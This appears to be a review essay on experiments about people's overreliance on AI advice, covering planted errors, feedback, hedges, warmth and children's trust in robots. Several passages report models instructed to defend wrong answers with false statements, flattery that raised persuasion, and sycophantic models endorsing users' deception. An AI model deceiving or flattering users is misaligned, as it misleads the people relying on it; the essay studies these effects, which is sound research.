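In the first experiment, 314 people took part and the model answered live. Participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. The model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new participants and a stored set of the model's wrong answers. This time, participants declined 44% of the time without AI and 3% with access to it.

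For some participants, the other three experiments added the ten-cent rewards and penalties described earlier.

| How participants got the advice | Payment | "I don't know", without AI | "I don't know", with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On request, with confidence ratings | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| On request, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
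| On request | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| On request | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

The result became news in July. Constantin (2026), in *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, reports that "I don't know" answers fell from 44% to 3%, accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and confidence rose from 30% to 76%. These figures match the preprint, but each pair comes from a different group of people. The 44% comes from the repeat of the first experiment, and the accuracy figures pool the unpaid participants in the last three experiments. The researchers measured confidence in only one experiment, where "I don't know" answers fell from 17% to 1%. Asking people how confident they were may have encouraged them to guess.

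The advice replaced correct answers as well as filling gaps in people's knowledge. Among unpaid participants in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically, the share of wrong answers was 92%, compared with 38% without AI. About 33 percentage points of that difference came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, and about 20 from people who would otherwise have answered correctly. Marcoccia and colleagues find this striking because people usually move only about a third of the way towards another person's advice.

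The 20-point difference in accuracy is less certain than the 33-point fall in "I don't know" answers, because only the accuracy figure depends on how the researchers marked the answers. One question asked what vehicle a character called Monica drives, and the marking scheme accepted "a car". A participant without AI who typed "a car" was therefore marked right, while one who copied the model's more specific "Fiat 500" was marked wrong. This was one of six questions, so it could in principle account for up to 17 points of the difference, though it probably accounts for much less. The marking worked in the other direction on a question about a cartoon turtle, because one of the three stored answers described it as green, which the scheme also accepted.

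Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that payment would make people more willing to admit ignorance, and that access to AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction was wrong in all three experiments, as AI did not reliably change the effect of payment. Payment raised the "I don't know" rate by a few percentage points at most in some comparisons and by nine in another. It also improved accuracy among people with AI, from 7% to 14% when the advice appeared automatically.

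The researchers conclude that AI changes people's willingness to use their own judgement, not their ability to use it. That fits the effort explanation, but they did not record whether paid participants looked up the answers elsewhere. Payment was also far from enough to stop participants from answering when they should have declined. Under the payment rule, someone who declined every question would have lost nothing, while the average participant would have lost about 39 cents over six questions if they saw the advice automatically and about 4 cents if they had no AI.

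### Five conversations with the same adviser

In these studies, only the paid group in Shaw and Nave's third experiment learned which answers were wrong. Jones and colleagues designed their study around this feedback. They also had each participant talk with the same adviser several times, which is closer to how people use ChatGPT than a single conversation is.

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in every answer. One question asked which way a helium balloon moves when the car it is in accelerates (the answer is forwards). The researchers then picked five of the questions, and the participant discussed each with the adviser by text message for up to five minutes before answering it again. The conversations averaged about six messages.

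The first four conversations established the adviser's track record. They covered two questions that the participant had confidently answered correctly and two that they had confidently answered incorrectly. The adviser supported the participant's answer in two of these conversations and opposed it in the other two. Depending on the group, it argued for the correct answer in all four, in two or in none. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the participant's original answer. The main measure was how often participants then switched to the adviser's answer.

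Some participants received ground-truth feedback, meaning that they learned the correct answer after each conversation. All 123 students in the first experiment received it, and none of the 128 in the second did. The third experiment randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not, and replaced the conversations with one-line hints for about half of them.

| Final question | Setting | Adviser right before | Adviser half right before | Adviser wrong before |
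|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Conversation, feedback | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | Conversation, no feedback | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| Participant sure and correct | Conversation, feedback | 67% | – | 21% |
| Participant sure and correct | Conversation, no feedback | 38% | – | 48% |
| Participant sure and correct | Hint, feedback | 25% | – | 6% |
| Participant sure and correct | Hint, no feedback | 19% | – | 16% |

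The 67% and 21% in the third experiment are both rates of following wrong advice, because the model was wrong on the final question whatever its record. When it had been right four times, 67% of participants gave up a correct answer that they had been almost certain of, compared with 21% when it had been wrong four times.

Without feedback, the track record made no detectable difference. The consistently wrong model persuaded 48% of participants and the helpful one 38%, but that gap could easily be due to chance. The result was clearer in the second experiment, where the figures were 89% and 90%.

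These results are the best evidence so far that overtrust persists because people lack feedback. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, and feedback alone made people sensitive to the adviser's record. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, feedback combined with payment also made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just more suspicious. They rejected wrong answers 42.3% of the time instead of 20.0%, and followed right ones 92.2% instead of 87.6%.

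Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high, and that people lose it when they see errors more than they gain it when they see successes. The first two experiments fit this conclusion, since a perfect record with feedback barely improved on no feedback (95% against 90%). The third fits less well, because feedback lowered the persuasiveness of the consistently wrong adviser from 48% to 21% but also raised that of the helpful one from 38% to 67%. Participants in the helpful group had just learned that the adviser was right about two questions they had confidently answered wrong, which gave them a good reason to doubt their certainty about the next one. Feedback can therefore make people more vulnerable to a rare error by a system that is usually right.

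Missing feedback cannot be the whole explanation either. In the second experiment, participants without feedback still noticed that something was wrong. When the adviser disagreed with them in the first four conversations, it persuaded them 83% of the time if it was always right and 53% of the time if it was always wrong. Afterwards they also rated the wrong adviser as making more errors. Yet although they had resisted some of its claims, they had not become warier of the adviser itself, and on the final question, where they were unsure of themselves, they followed both advisers equally.

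### Hints, human advisers and flattery

The hints were included to test whether conversation adds anything to a bare recommendation. Each hint gave the supposedly correct answer in a single sentence, without reasons, under the label "The LLM Assistant says". On the final question, hints persuaded 17% of participants and conversations persuaded 42%. Participants could have been judging answers by how well they read, or weighing the arguments, which the hints lacked. The instructions also differed, describing the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant" and the conversation partner simply as an adviser.

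When participants received feedback, the adviser's track record mattered whether the advice came as one-line hints or in conversation. One-line hints build hardly any rapport, so people may simply have learned how often the source was right, as they would with a weather forecast. Social habits therefore aren't needed to explain the effect of the track record, although conversation may still make advice more persuasive.

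In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human advisers. They recruited 386 American adults online and asked some of them to play the adviser. Everyone who received advice also received feedback. Across all five conversations, participants ended with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures include conversations in which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. When the first conversation began with a disagreement, participants ended with GPT-5's answer 83% of the time and with the human adviser's 50% of the time.

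This comparison is weak evidence that people trust machines more than they trust other people. The human advisers were ordinary participants, and an expert such as a physics teacher would have been more persuasive. They had to defend whichever answer they were assigned, which nearly half the time was not the one they had chosen themselves. GPT-5's messages were also about four times as long. Even when the humans were defending a correct answer, they made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for GPT-5. One wrote that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall.

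The researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was human, but asked them to guess at the end. An AI was the guess of 94% of those who had talked to GPT-5 and 53% of those who had talked to a person. The split in the second group allows a rough test of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are precise and impartial. If that belief drove persuasion, human advisers should have done better when participants took them for machines, but they did about equally well either way (51% and 47%). The results also don't suggest that people defer to AI because it seems human, since GPT-5 was more persuasive than the human advisers even though nearly everyone recognised it as a machine.

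To find out which tactics worked, the team had GPT-5.5 label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, after two researchers had labelled a sample by hand. Flattery, which meant complimenting the participant's intelligence or reasoning, had the strongest link with success. The odds that a model won a disagreement were about 1.5 times as high in conversations that contained flattery, and 2.5 times as high when it appeared in the model's first message. This link might arise because models flatter people who already seem likely to agree. The analysis of first messages reduces this problem by accounting for how the participant opened the conversation, but only an experiment that varied flattery at random could rule it out. Flattery is not essential, because GPT-5 was still very persuasive although it used flattery in only 8% of comparable conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

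As in Shaw and Nave's study, people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, were harder to persuade. In the first three experiments, the adviser's success rate was about four percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in this trait. Participants who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability gave more correct answers at the start, but they were no harder to persuade. Both findings fit the effort explanation, since picking apart a dense argument takes work. But the four-point difference is small compared with the 46-point difference between good and bad track records when participants received feedback.

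### Do planted errors exaggerate the problem?

The obvious objection to all three studies is that their assistants were wrong far more often than a good chatbot, which naturally makes AI look harmful. About half of the assistant's answers were wrong in Shaw and Nave's puzzles, and nearly all were wrong in the film questions. Current systems get roughly one in ten short factual questions wrong, and sometimes less.

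Shaw and Nave's own results show how much the error rate matters. If an assistant is right a share *a* of the time, and people behave as they did in the laboratory, their expected accuracy with it is

71.0*a* + 31.5(1 − *a*).

With an assistant that is right half the time, people's accuracy would be about 51%, compared with 45.8% when they worked alone. With one that is right 90% of the time, it would be 67%. Access to the assistant lowers accuracy only if it is right less than about 36% of the time. The experiment is therefore compatible with AI making people more accurate overall, even though participants followed four out of five wrong answers.

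The calculation assumes that people are equally likely to catch an error whether errors are common or rare, but their responses to GPT-5's track record suggest otherwise. When participants received feedback, they sided with GPT-5 in 90% of final disagreements after it had given four correct answers, but in only 55% after two correct and two wrong. A more reliable system makes fewer errors, but its users are probably less likely to catch each one. Experiments with planted errors therefore exaggerate how often people end up with wrong answers, but may understate how readily they accept a wrong answer from a good model.

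Marcoccia and colleagues reply that they wanted to isolate what happens when an answer is available and wrong, not to estimate the accuracy of AI assistants. They also acknowledge that nobody has tested whether "I don't know" would become as rare if the advice were usually correct. When they put their questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in July 2026, these newer models often answered correctly, although all three failed the question about Monica's car.

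Planted errors also differ from ordinary ones. Shaw and Nave's assistant always gave the answer that people were already inclined to give, which makes an error unusually hard to notice. The models in the study by Jones and colleagues were trying to deceive, and made false statements in 94% of the conversations in which they defended a wrong answer. An ordinary chatbot has no instructions to stand by its mistakes. Even with such instructions, the models abandoned the wrong answer to a version of the lily-pad puzzle about a jar of sourdough in 54% of the conversations in which they were supposed to defend it. Jones and colleagues point out that accidental errors might be more persuasive than deliberate ones.

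Participants also had little opportunity to check the chatbot's answers. Jones and colleagues told them not to use Google or textbooks and excluded those who admitted doing so, while Shaw and Nave told their online participants not to use outside help. These rules make the experiments better controlled, but they rule out the simplest way to catch a chatbot's error. The results therefore show how well people detect mistakes by thinking, but very little about how often they would look something up at home.

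Another fair criticism of these experiments is that the stakes were low. Misremembering the colour of a football kit has little consequence, and someone with chest pain might be more careful. Payment did make participants more careful, but the sums were tiny and the improvement was incomplete. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, each correct answer earned 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery. Participants who received this payment and feedback solved 64.2% of puzzles when they had no access to AI, but only 45.5% when the assistant was wrong. No one has yet tested whether a much larger reward would close the gap.

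### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Following a usually reliable source is not a bad policy just because it sometimes leads to wrong answers. This defence applies to the participants who followed the AI on the film questions.

Participants' trust in the adviser seems harder to defend in Jones and colleagues' first experiment, because feedback had just shown them that it had failed four times in a row. Even so, 61% accepted its answer to the fifth question. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have changed their answers by chance, because they were so unsure of them.

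Even this can be reasonable. Suppose that a participant has seen 20 chatbot answers in the past and 18 were right. After four errors the record is 18 out of 24, or 75%. Her average confidence on the final question was about 21 on a scale from 0 (a pure guess) to 100 (certain), which means roughly a 60% chance of being right. There are only two options and the adviser disagrees with her, so exactly one of them is right. If their errors are independent, the odds in favour of the adviser are

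(0.75 × 0.40) : (0.25 × 0.60) = 0.30 : 0.15,

or two to one. She should switch.

The weak point in this defence is its assumption that the adviser was an ordinary chatbot that happened to make several errors. If a system is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, the chance of four wrong answers in a row is 1 in 10,000. A participant who considered those odds would suspect that this adviser was different and give her earlier experience much less weight. The instructions had also warned her that the adviser might not always be correct.

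Participants' confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right. Across the experiments, 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, because the researchers had chosen questions that mislead people. Deferring seems harder to justify when a participant was sure of her own answer, but if she had just learned how often she was wrong when sure, she had good reason to listen to an adviser with a perfect record, even when its next answer was wrong.

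Overreliance is easiest to excuse in the participants who received no feedback. They could not lower their trust in response to errors they had not seen, and a good opinion of chatbots formed elsewhere would have been enough to keep them following the advice. Their overreliance would then be due to a lack of information rather than bad reasoning.

Rational deference is a less convincing explanation for participants who did receive feedback, because they rated the adviser poorly. At the end of the first experiment, they rated how often the consistently wrong adviser had been incorrect at 5.6 on a seven-point scale, and how likely they would be to follow its advice in real life at 2.5. Someone who thought it was still right three times out of four would be very unlikely to give those ratings. However, they gave the ratings after learning the answer to the final question, so some may have formed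 their low opinion only after following the adviser one last time.

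## Experiments on tone, stated confidence and presentation

The studies in the previous section mostly varied whether the chatbot was right. Other researchers have varied how sure it sounds, how much it writes, how friendly it is, and what people have heard about such systems beforehand.

### The gap between a model's confidence and its readers' belief

An LLM assigns a probability to each word it might write next, and researchers can use these probabilities to measure how strongly it favours its own answer. Ordinary users never see this internal confidence. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared it with readers' confidence in the models' answers. For multiple-choice questions, they took the probabilities that GPT-3.5 and PaLM2 gave to options A to D and scaled them to add up to one. For trivia questions, they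 asked GPT-4o mini whether its own short answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the first experiment, 122 people in the United States read the questions with the models' ordinary explanations, including the models' own errors, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

The expected calibration error is calculated the same way for the model's confidence and the readers'. Answers are grouped by confidence, and each group's average confidence is compared with the share of its answers that were right. The expected calibration error is the average of these differences, with larger groups given more weight. The calibration gap is the readers' error minus the model's. Here is an invented example with 100 answers, 53 of them right.

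| Whose confidence | Confidence | Answers | Right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readers | 90% | 60 | 33 (55%) | 35 points |
| Readers | 60% | 40 | 20 (50%) | 10 points |
| Model | 75% | 50 | 36 (72%) | 3 points |
| Model | 40% | 50 | 17 (34%) | 6 points |

The readers' error is 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 10 = 25 points. The model's is 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 6 = 4.5 points, so the gap is 20.5 points.

A reader can be perfectly calibrated and still not know which answers to reject. Someone who gave every one of these answers a 53% chance of being right, for example, would have no calibration error. Steyvers and colleagues therefore also measured the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. With ties counted as half, the readers in the example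 score 0.52 and the model 0.69.

In the experiment, the models' internal confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78, while the readers scored about 0.59 or 0.60. The readers' calibration error was also much larger, and on the multiple-choice questions this was mainly because readers overestimated the quality of the answers.

The size of the calibration gap depends partly on how Steyvers and colleagues chose the questions. They wanted an even spread of model confidence, so they included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the selected questions correctly, so someone with a fair idea of a chatbot's usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The low AUC is harder to attribute to the choice of questions, because a reader who could recognise wrong answers would have scored well however many there were.

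In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also answered the questions themselves, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions, so disagreeing with it slightly lowered their scores.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the models' stated confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and used explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations, for example, had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the third version was a single sentence of about nine words with no reasons. Readers believed explanations more when they were longer or worded with more certainty. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones (the AUC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentences). These results are consistent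 with readers judging an answer partly by its style.

### Hedges

If readers respond to "I'm not sure", a chatbot could use the phrase when its internal confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, and both gaps narrowed. But no participant used a chatbot that matched its hedges to its confidence, so the simulation can't show whether people would still pay attention to the hedges after seeing a dozen of them.

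Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested how hedges in AI answers affect people's decisions. They gave 404 people in the United States eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source they liked. Three of the four groups saw answers from Microsoft's Copilot in Bing, collected in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that four answers were right and four were wrong, and the errors were Copilot's own. In two of these groups, they added a hedge to the start of half the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems…") or in an impersonal form ("There is uncertainty, but it seems…").

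| Group | Participants' accuracy when the AI was right | Participants' accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI with impersonal hedges | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI with first-person hedges | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 64.7% |

First-person hedges raised participants' accuracy by about 15 points where the AI was wrong, with no visible drop where it was right. This breakdown was exploratory, but it is consistent with the planned analysis, in which first-person hedges reduced overall agreement with the AI from 80.9% to 74.8%.

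Even so, people without AI did much better on the questions that Copilot got wrong. They reported searching the internet for 93% of the questions, compared with 19% among people who saw unhedged answers, so the AI's answer largely replaced searching. Participants with AI said they had relied on its linked sources for about two thirds of the questions, but they clicked on a link for only about one third.

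The table also shows how accurate the AI would have to be to help. If the AI is right in a share *a* of cases, the expected accuracy is 88.5*a* + 33.0(1 − *a*) for people who see its unhedged answers and 77.9*a* + 64.7(1 − *a*) for people without AI. The AI therefore helps only if it is right more than about 75% of the time. With first-person hedges, this threshold falls to about 58%. In Shaw and Nave's laboratory experiment with puzzles it was only 36%, probably because people without AI there could not look anything up. These thresholds assume that people would behave the same way with a more accurate system, which is doubtful.

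It isn't clear which form of hedge works better. The comparison between groups favours first-person hedges, but within the groups, impersonal hedges had the clearer effect. People who saw impersonal hedges agreed with 70.9% of the hedged answers and 84.7% of the unhedged ones. People who saw first-person hedges agreed with 73.4% and 79.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only first-person hedges made people less willing to use the system in future.

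Kim and colleagues added the hedges at random, so participants couldn't use them to tell whether an answer was wrong. A real chatbot's hedges could be more informative, but they would still be imperfect. According to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026), models' confidence signals mostly achieve an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. In the paper's example, a model that cuts its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least certain answers has to discard more than half of its correct answers. A chatbot that hedged instead of withholding would also have to put warnings on many correct answers, and its users might learn to ignore the warnings.

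Information is also lost when a model puts its confidence into words. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four signals of confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Internal probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by the consistency of repeated answers, then verbal hedges, and finally percentages the model stated. Readers also interpret confidence phrases imprecisely. When native speakers marked the range of confidence that an English phrase conveyed, it was about 23 points wide on average. Italian and Hindi speakers inferred more confidence from weak phrases than speakers of the other languages did, and Japanese speakers inferred less from strong ones. These differences are tentative because each language had only seven to ten annotators.

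Some people also ignore signals of uncertainty or don't know how to interpret them. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), participants checked an LLM's answers to medical questions using various displays of uncertainty. Several complained that they did not understand where the certainty values came from, and others saw no reason to check, including one who wrote that "AI was enough".

### Warmth and conversation

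Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, studied chatbot warmth under fairly natural conditions. Their 199 participants answered six multiple-choice questions with a GPT-4.1 chatbot and could also consult search engines or other chatbots, while a browser extension recorded the pages they opened. The chatbot's first answer was wrong for three of the six questions. The researchers had obtained these wrong answers by asking GPT-4.1 repeatedly until it made a mistake. About half of the participants saw answers in a neutral style. The others saw the same content with emojis, emotional words, the opening "Amazing question!" and a friendly closing line.

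The odds that participants agreed with a wrong answer were about twice as high when the chatbot was warm as when it was neutral. Someone with a 50% chance of agreeing with a wrong answer from the neutral chatbot would have about a 67% chance of agreeing with it from the warm one (95% confidence interval about 52% to 80%). This estimate is very imprecise.

Warmth seems to have made people somewhat more likely to agree with the chatbot, whether it was right or wrong. Yazan and colleagues stress that the effect was significant only for wrong answers, which they find especially worrying, but the estimated effect for right answers was almost as large (0.66 compared with 0.72 on the scale of their model) and narrowly missed significance. Warmth also did not reliably reduce accuracy on the questions the chatbot got wrong. Agreement with wrong answers could rise without accuracy falling because each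 question had four options, and some of the people the warm chatbot persuaded might otherwise have picked a different wrong answer.

They also describe the influence of warmth as indirect and subconscious, but their analysis does not establish this. An indirect effect works through an intermediate step, such as less checking, and warmth did not predict whether people opened other pages. Warmth could have raised people's trust in chatbots, but the researchers measured trust after the conversations and then held it constant in the analysis, which would remove that effect from the estimate. The remaining effect looks more like a direct one, or one that works through something they did not measure. Still, only seven participants mentioned the chatbot's warmth when explaining their decisions, and four of those held it against the chatbot.

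How often people checked the chatbot's answers varied far more than its warmth could explain. Of the 199 participants, 82 opened ordinary web pages for all six questions and 63 never opened any. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to check other sources. In the analysis of wrong answers, a one-standard-deviation increase in trust had about the same effect on agreement as switching from a neutral to a warm chatbot.

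There is better evidence that conversational delivery has an indirect effect. *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, *Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication*) describes an experiment in which 477 people tried what they believed was a new AI health assistant. Each participant submitted one prompt from a prepared set and received planted misinformation in either a more or a less conversational style. In *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), a Penn State news article, Liao gives the example of a claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

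People trusted the more conversational assistant more. Liao and Sundar found that its style weakened the negative side of the machine heuristic, the belief that machines are mechanical, and that trust rose as this belief weakened. The study therefore examined a possible explanation for the effect. However, the researchers varied the style and not the belief, so people may have thought of the assistant as less mechanical because they already found it credible. Participants also only rated credibility and did not have to make a decision based on the ginger claim.

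### Machine, tool or companion

People also form ideas about chatbots before they use one. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute to Them* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026), participants watched a video of under five minutes that presented LLMs as machines, tools or companions. A comparison group saw no video. The machine video explained how LLMs generate text, the tool video covered what they are useful for, and the companion video described them as social partners with their own intentions.

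In the first study, 470 people rated how much LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or having intentions. The companion video raised the average rating to 2.76 on a seven-point scale, compared with 2.40 in the other groups. But stated trust in LLMs was lowest after the companion video, at 4.31, and highest after the tool video, at 4.77.

Nine months later, Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants, who also answered eight factual questions with the help of a fictitious assistant called Theta. GPT-4o had generated Theta's answers in advance. By design, half were wrong and half contradicted themselves. In one, Theta concluded that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal, then added that diving was banned there. The companion video again raised people's beliefs about what LLMs can think and feel, but the videos made almost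 no difference to how often people adopted Theta's answers, with rates between 74% and 77% in all four groups.

The machine video was the exception because it made people more alert to contradictions. Those who watched it adopted 87% of the consistent answers but only 57% of the inconsistent ones, a larger drop than in the other groups. Explaining how LLMs work may therefore encourage closer reading, but it would not help people catch an error in a coherent paragraph, which is the kind of error chatbots make more often.

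These results count against the idea that people overrely on chatbots because they see them as persons. Participants came to see LLMs as more like persons but relied on them no more than before. However, a short video influences people less than months of friendly conversation would, and people answering trivia questions have little reason to care whether Theta has intentions.

### Medical and legal advice from an unknown source

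Some experiments compare AI answers with those of professionals and hide who wrote them. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (*NEJM AI*, 2025), Shruthi Shekar, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 300 lay people to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors on an online health platform had written some of the answers, and GPT-3, a now very old model, had produced the rest. Physicians had sorted the GPT-3 answers into accurate and inaccurate ones.

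The participants could not reliably tell the AI's answers from the doctors'. They rated the inaccurate AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers, and said they would be about as likely to act on them. Because the errors occurred naturally, this is good evidence that lay readers can miss mistakes a doctor would catch. It is weaker evidence that people trust AI in particular, because the participants often did not know that an AI had written an answer. They trusted accurate AI answers more when told that the answers came from a doctor.

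Eike Schneiders, Tina Seabrooke and colleagues found a similar result with legal advice in *Objection Overruled!*, a paper from the 2025 CHI conference on human-computer interaction. Their three experiments involved 288 people. Participants were more willing to act on advice from an LLM than on advice from lawyers, but only when they did not know the source. In the third experiment, participants could tell the two kinds of text apart somewhat better than chance, so the preference does not depend on the texts being indistinguishable.

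Preferring the LLM's advice is a mistake only if the advice is worse, and these experiments measured willingness to act, not its quality. They do show that people liked the advice for the text itself rather than for the label "AI". Knowing where the text came from made them, if anything, more cautious.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng, Cinoo Lee and colleagues found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone.

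The team then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who received sycophantic responses became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues chose at random who received sycophantic responses, so their results are stronger evidence than the link between flattery and persuasion that Jones and colleagues found. But a quarrel has no agreed right answer, so it is hard to say how much trust the model deserved. Still, agreement is a poor reason to trust a model more, because on any yes-or-no question, a model that always agrees with its user is exactly as accurate as the user alone.

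### Which cues matter most

The experiments used different tasks and measured different outcomes, so their results cannot be ranked exactly. However, Kim et al., Yazan et al. and Chen et al. all recorded whether people adopted the AI's answer.

| Change in presentation | Effect on adopting the AI's answer |
|---|---|
| The answer contradicts itself (Chen and colleagues) | From 85% to 62% |
| First-person hedges on half the answers (Kim and colleagues) | From 67% to 52% of wrong answers |
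| Impersonal hedges on half the answers (Kim and colleagues) | From 67% to 60% of wrong answers |
| Warm style (Yazan and colleagues) | Odds about doubled for wrong answers, with wide uncertainty |
| Companion video instead of none (Chen and colleagues) | From 76% to 77% |

The largest effect came from a contradiction, which is a fault in content more than in manner. People read what a chatbot writes and penalise it for not making sense, but they are much worse at noticing that a sensible answer is false. In the experiment with Theta, participants adopted 80% of the wrong answers and 71% of the right ones. The difference could be due to chance, but it gives no sign that participants could tell right answers from wrong ones. Among the cues that concern only manner, hedges have the best-supported effect on behaviour. That effect is small compared with the 46-point difference that the adviser's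 track record made in the third experiment by Jones and colleagues, when participants learned the correct answers.

The results conflict most over whether a chatbot gains trust by seeming human. In Liao and Sundar's experiment, a conversational style made the assistant seem less mechanical, which increased trust. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, people who had heard LLMs described as companions trusted them less than people who had heard them described as tools. Perhaps a personal manner makes a particular answer more convincing, while many people think calling software a companion is an exaggeration. The difference could also come from the questions, since Liao and Sundar asked about one piece of health information and Chen and colleagues asked about the output of LLMs in general.

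The evidence on length is also mixed. Longer explanations raised belief in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments. In Schneiders and colleagues' study, however, lawyers wrote longer advice than the LLM, in simpler language, and people were less willing to follow the lawyers' advice. Readers may take length as a sign of knowledge only when the text also sounds expert. An experiment could test this by varying length and vocabulary separately while keeping the facts the same.

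## Experiments with children

Experiments only partly support the idea that children overtrust AI more than adults do, which we might expect because children know less and have fewer ways to look things up. Most of the evidence concerns machines that spoke scripted lines, because developmental psychologists applied their existing method for studying whom children believe to robots and voice assistants before chatbots became common.

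### The selective-trust method

Selective trust is a learner's preference for informants who have been accurate before. PsyPost's *Young children are more likely to trust information from robots over humans* describes how Stower and colleagues measured it in 2024 with 111 children aged three to six. In the first stage, each child watched videos in which a human and a robot named familiar objects. An unreliable informant might call a ball a cup. The children already knew the right words, so they could tell who was wrong.

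The second stage used objects the child had never seen. The researchers first asked whether the child wanted to ask the human or the robot for an object's name (an ask trial). Both informants then gave a name, and the child said which name was correct (an endorse trial). Because the child could not know the answer, she had to rely on her judgment of the informants. Finally, the researchers assessed which informant the child liked better with questions such as which one she would rather tell a secret.

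A child who guessed would side with the accurate informant half the time. But if the robot is always accurate, a preference for accuracy looks the same as a preference for robots. Researchers can separate these preferences by swapping which informant is accurate, as in this invented example with equal numbers of children in each row.

| Who named the familiar objects correctly | Children who believe the robot | Children who believe the human |
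|---|---|---|
| The robot | 80% | 20% |
| The human | 40% | 60% |

Here children believe the accurate informant 70% of the time on average, 20 points above chance, and the robot 60% of the time, 10 points above chance. They somewhat prefer robots, but accuracy affects their choices twice as much.

The method tests whether children lower their trust after errors they recognise, but not what they do when they don't recognise an error. When a child asks a chatbot about something she doesn't know, most of its errors will be ones she doesn't recognise. Using familiar objects lets children check the informant's answers, much like the ground-truth feedback that Jones and colleagues gave some of their adult participants. Without that feedback, the adults' trust barely responded to the adviser's record. An informant who misnames every ball and shoe is also much easier to catch than a chatbot that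 answers nine questions in ten correctly.

It is also uncertain how far results with robots and smart speakers apply to chatbots. Murugavel and Girouard write in *Children's Trust in AI Chatbots* that children often prefer such devices to human sources, but that it is an open question whether they also prefer AI. They studied this question with 125 children aged 7 to 14. An Emory University study, advertised to families in the Morality and Development Lab's *Do you trust the AI?*, introduces children aged 6 to 9 to two AI bots that make claims about new things, such as that a food is tasty.

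### Preschoolers and robots

In a study of three- to five-year-olds, Li and Yow found that even the three-year-olds took into account how reliable a human or robot informant had been, according to Asia Research News' *Robots versus humans*. Li explains that children "trust those who were reliable in the past". However, the younger children trusted an inaccurate human more than an inaccurate robot, while the older ones did not.

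An experiment at Concordia University in Canada supports the same conclusion. The Sector's *Do preschoolers prefer to learn from competent robots, or incompetent humans?* reports that children watched a video in which Nao, a small humanoid robot, was competent and the young woman sitting next to it was not. Three-year-olds showed no preference between them, but five-year-olds were much more likely to want to learn from the robot. This corresponds to only the first row of the invented table, so the five-year-olds may have been responding to the robot's accuracy, to the robot itself, or to both. Li and Yow's result helps in interpreting the three-year-olds' lack of preference. Very young children may keep trusting a person who makes mistakes, perhaps because they learned nearly everything they know from people.

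Stower and colleagues, however, found that children of similar ages were more likely to trust the robot than the human. Helm reports in *Children Trust Robots Over Humans In Stunning Discovery* that they were also more accepting of the robot's mistakes, whereas the younger children in Li and Yow's study were more forgiving of the human. A child who has just met a talking robot may find it more interesting than another adult, and a single-session experiment can't show whether that interest would fade.

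### Explanations that explain nothing

Haber, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Children Evaluate Scientific Explanations Provided by Digital Voice Assistants*, tested whether children aged four to six hold machines and people to the same standard. They used explanations because even a young child may notice that one is empty, whereas names for new objects are arbitrary, so a child can't judge them on their merits.

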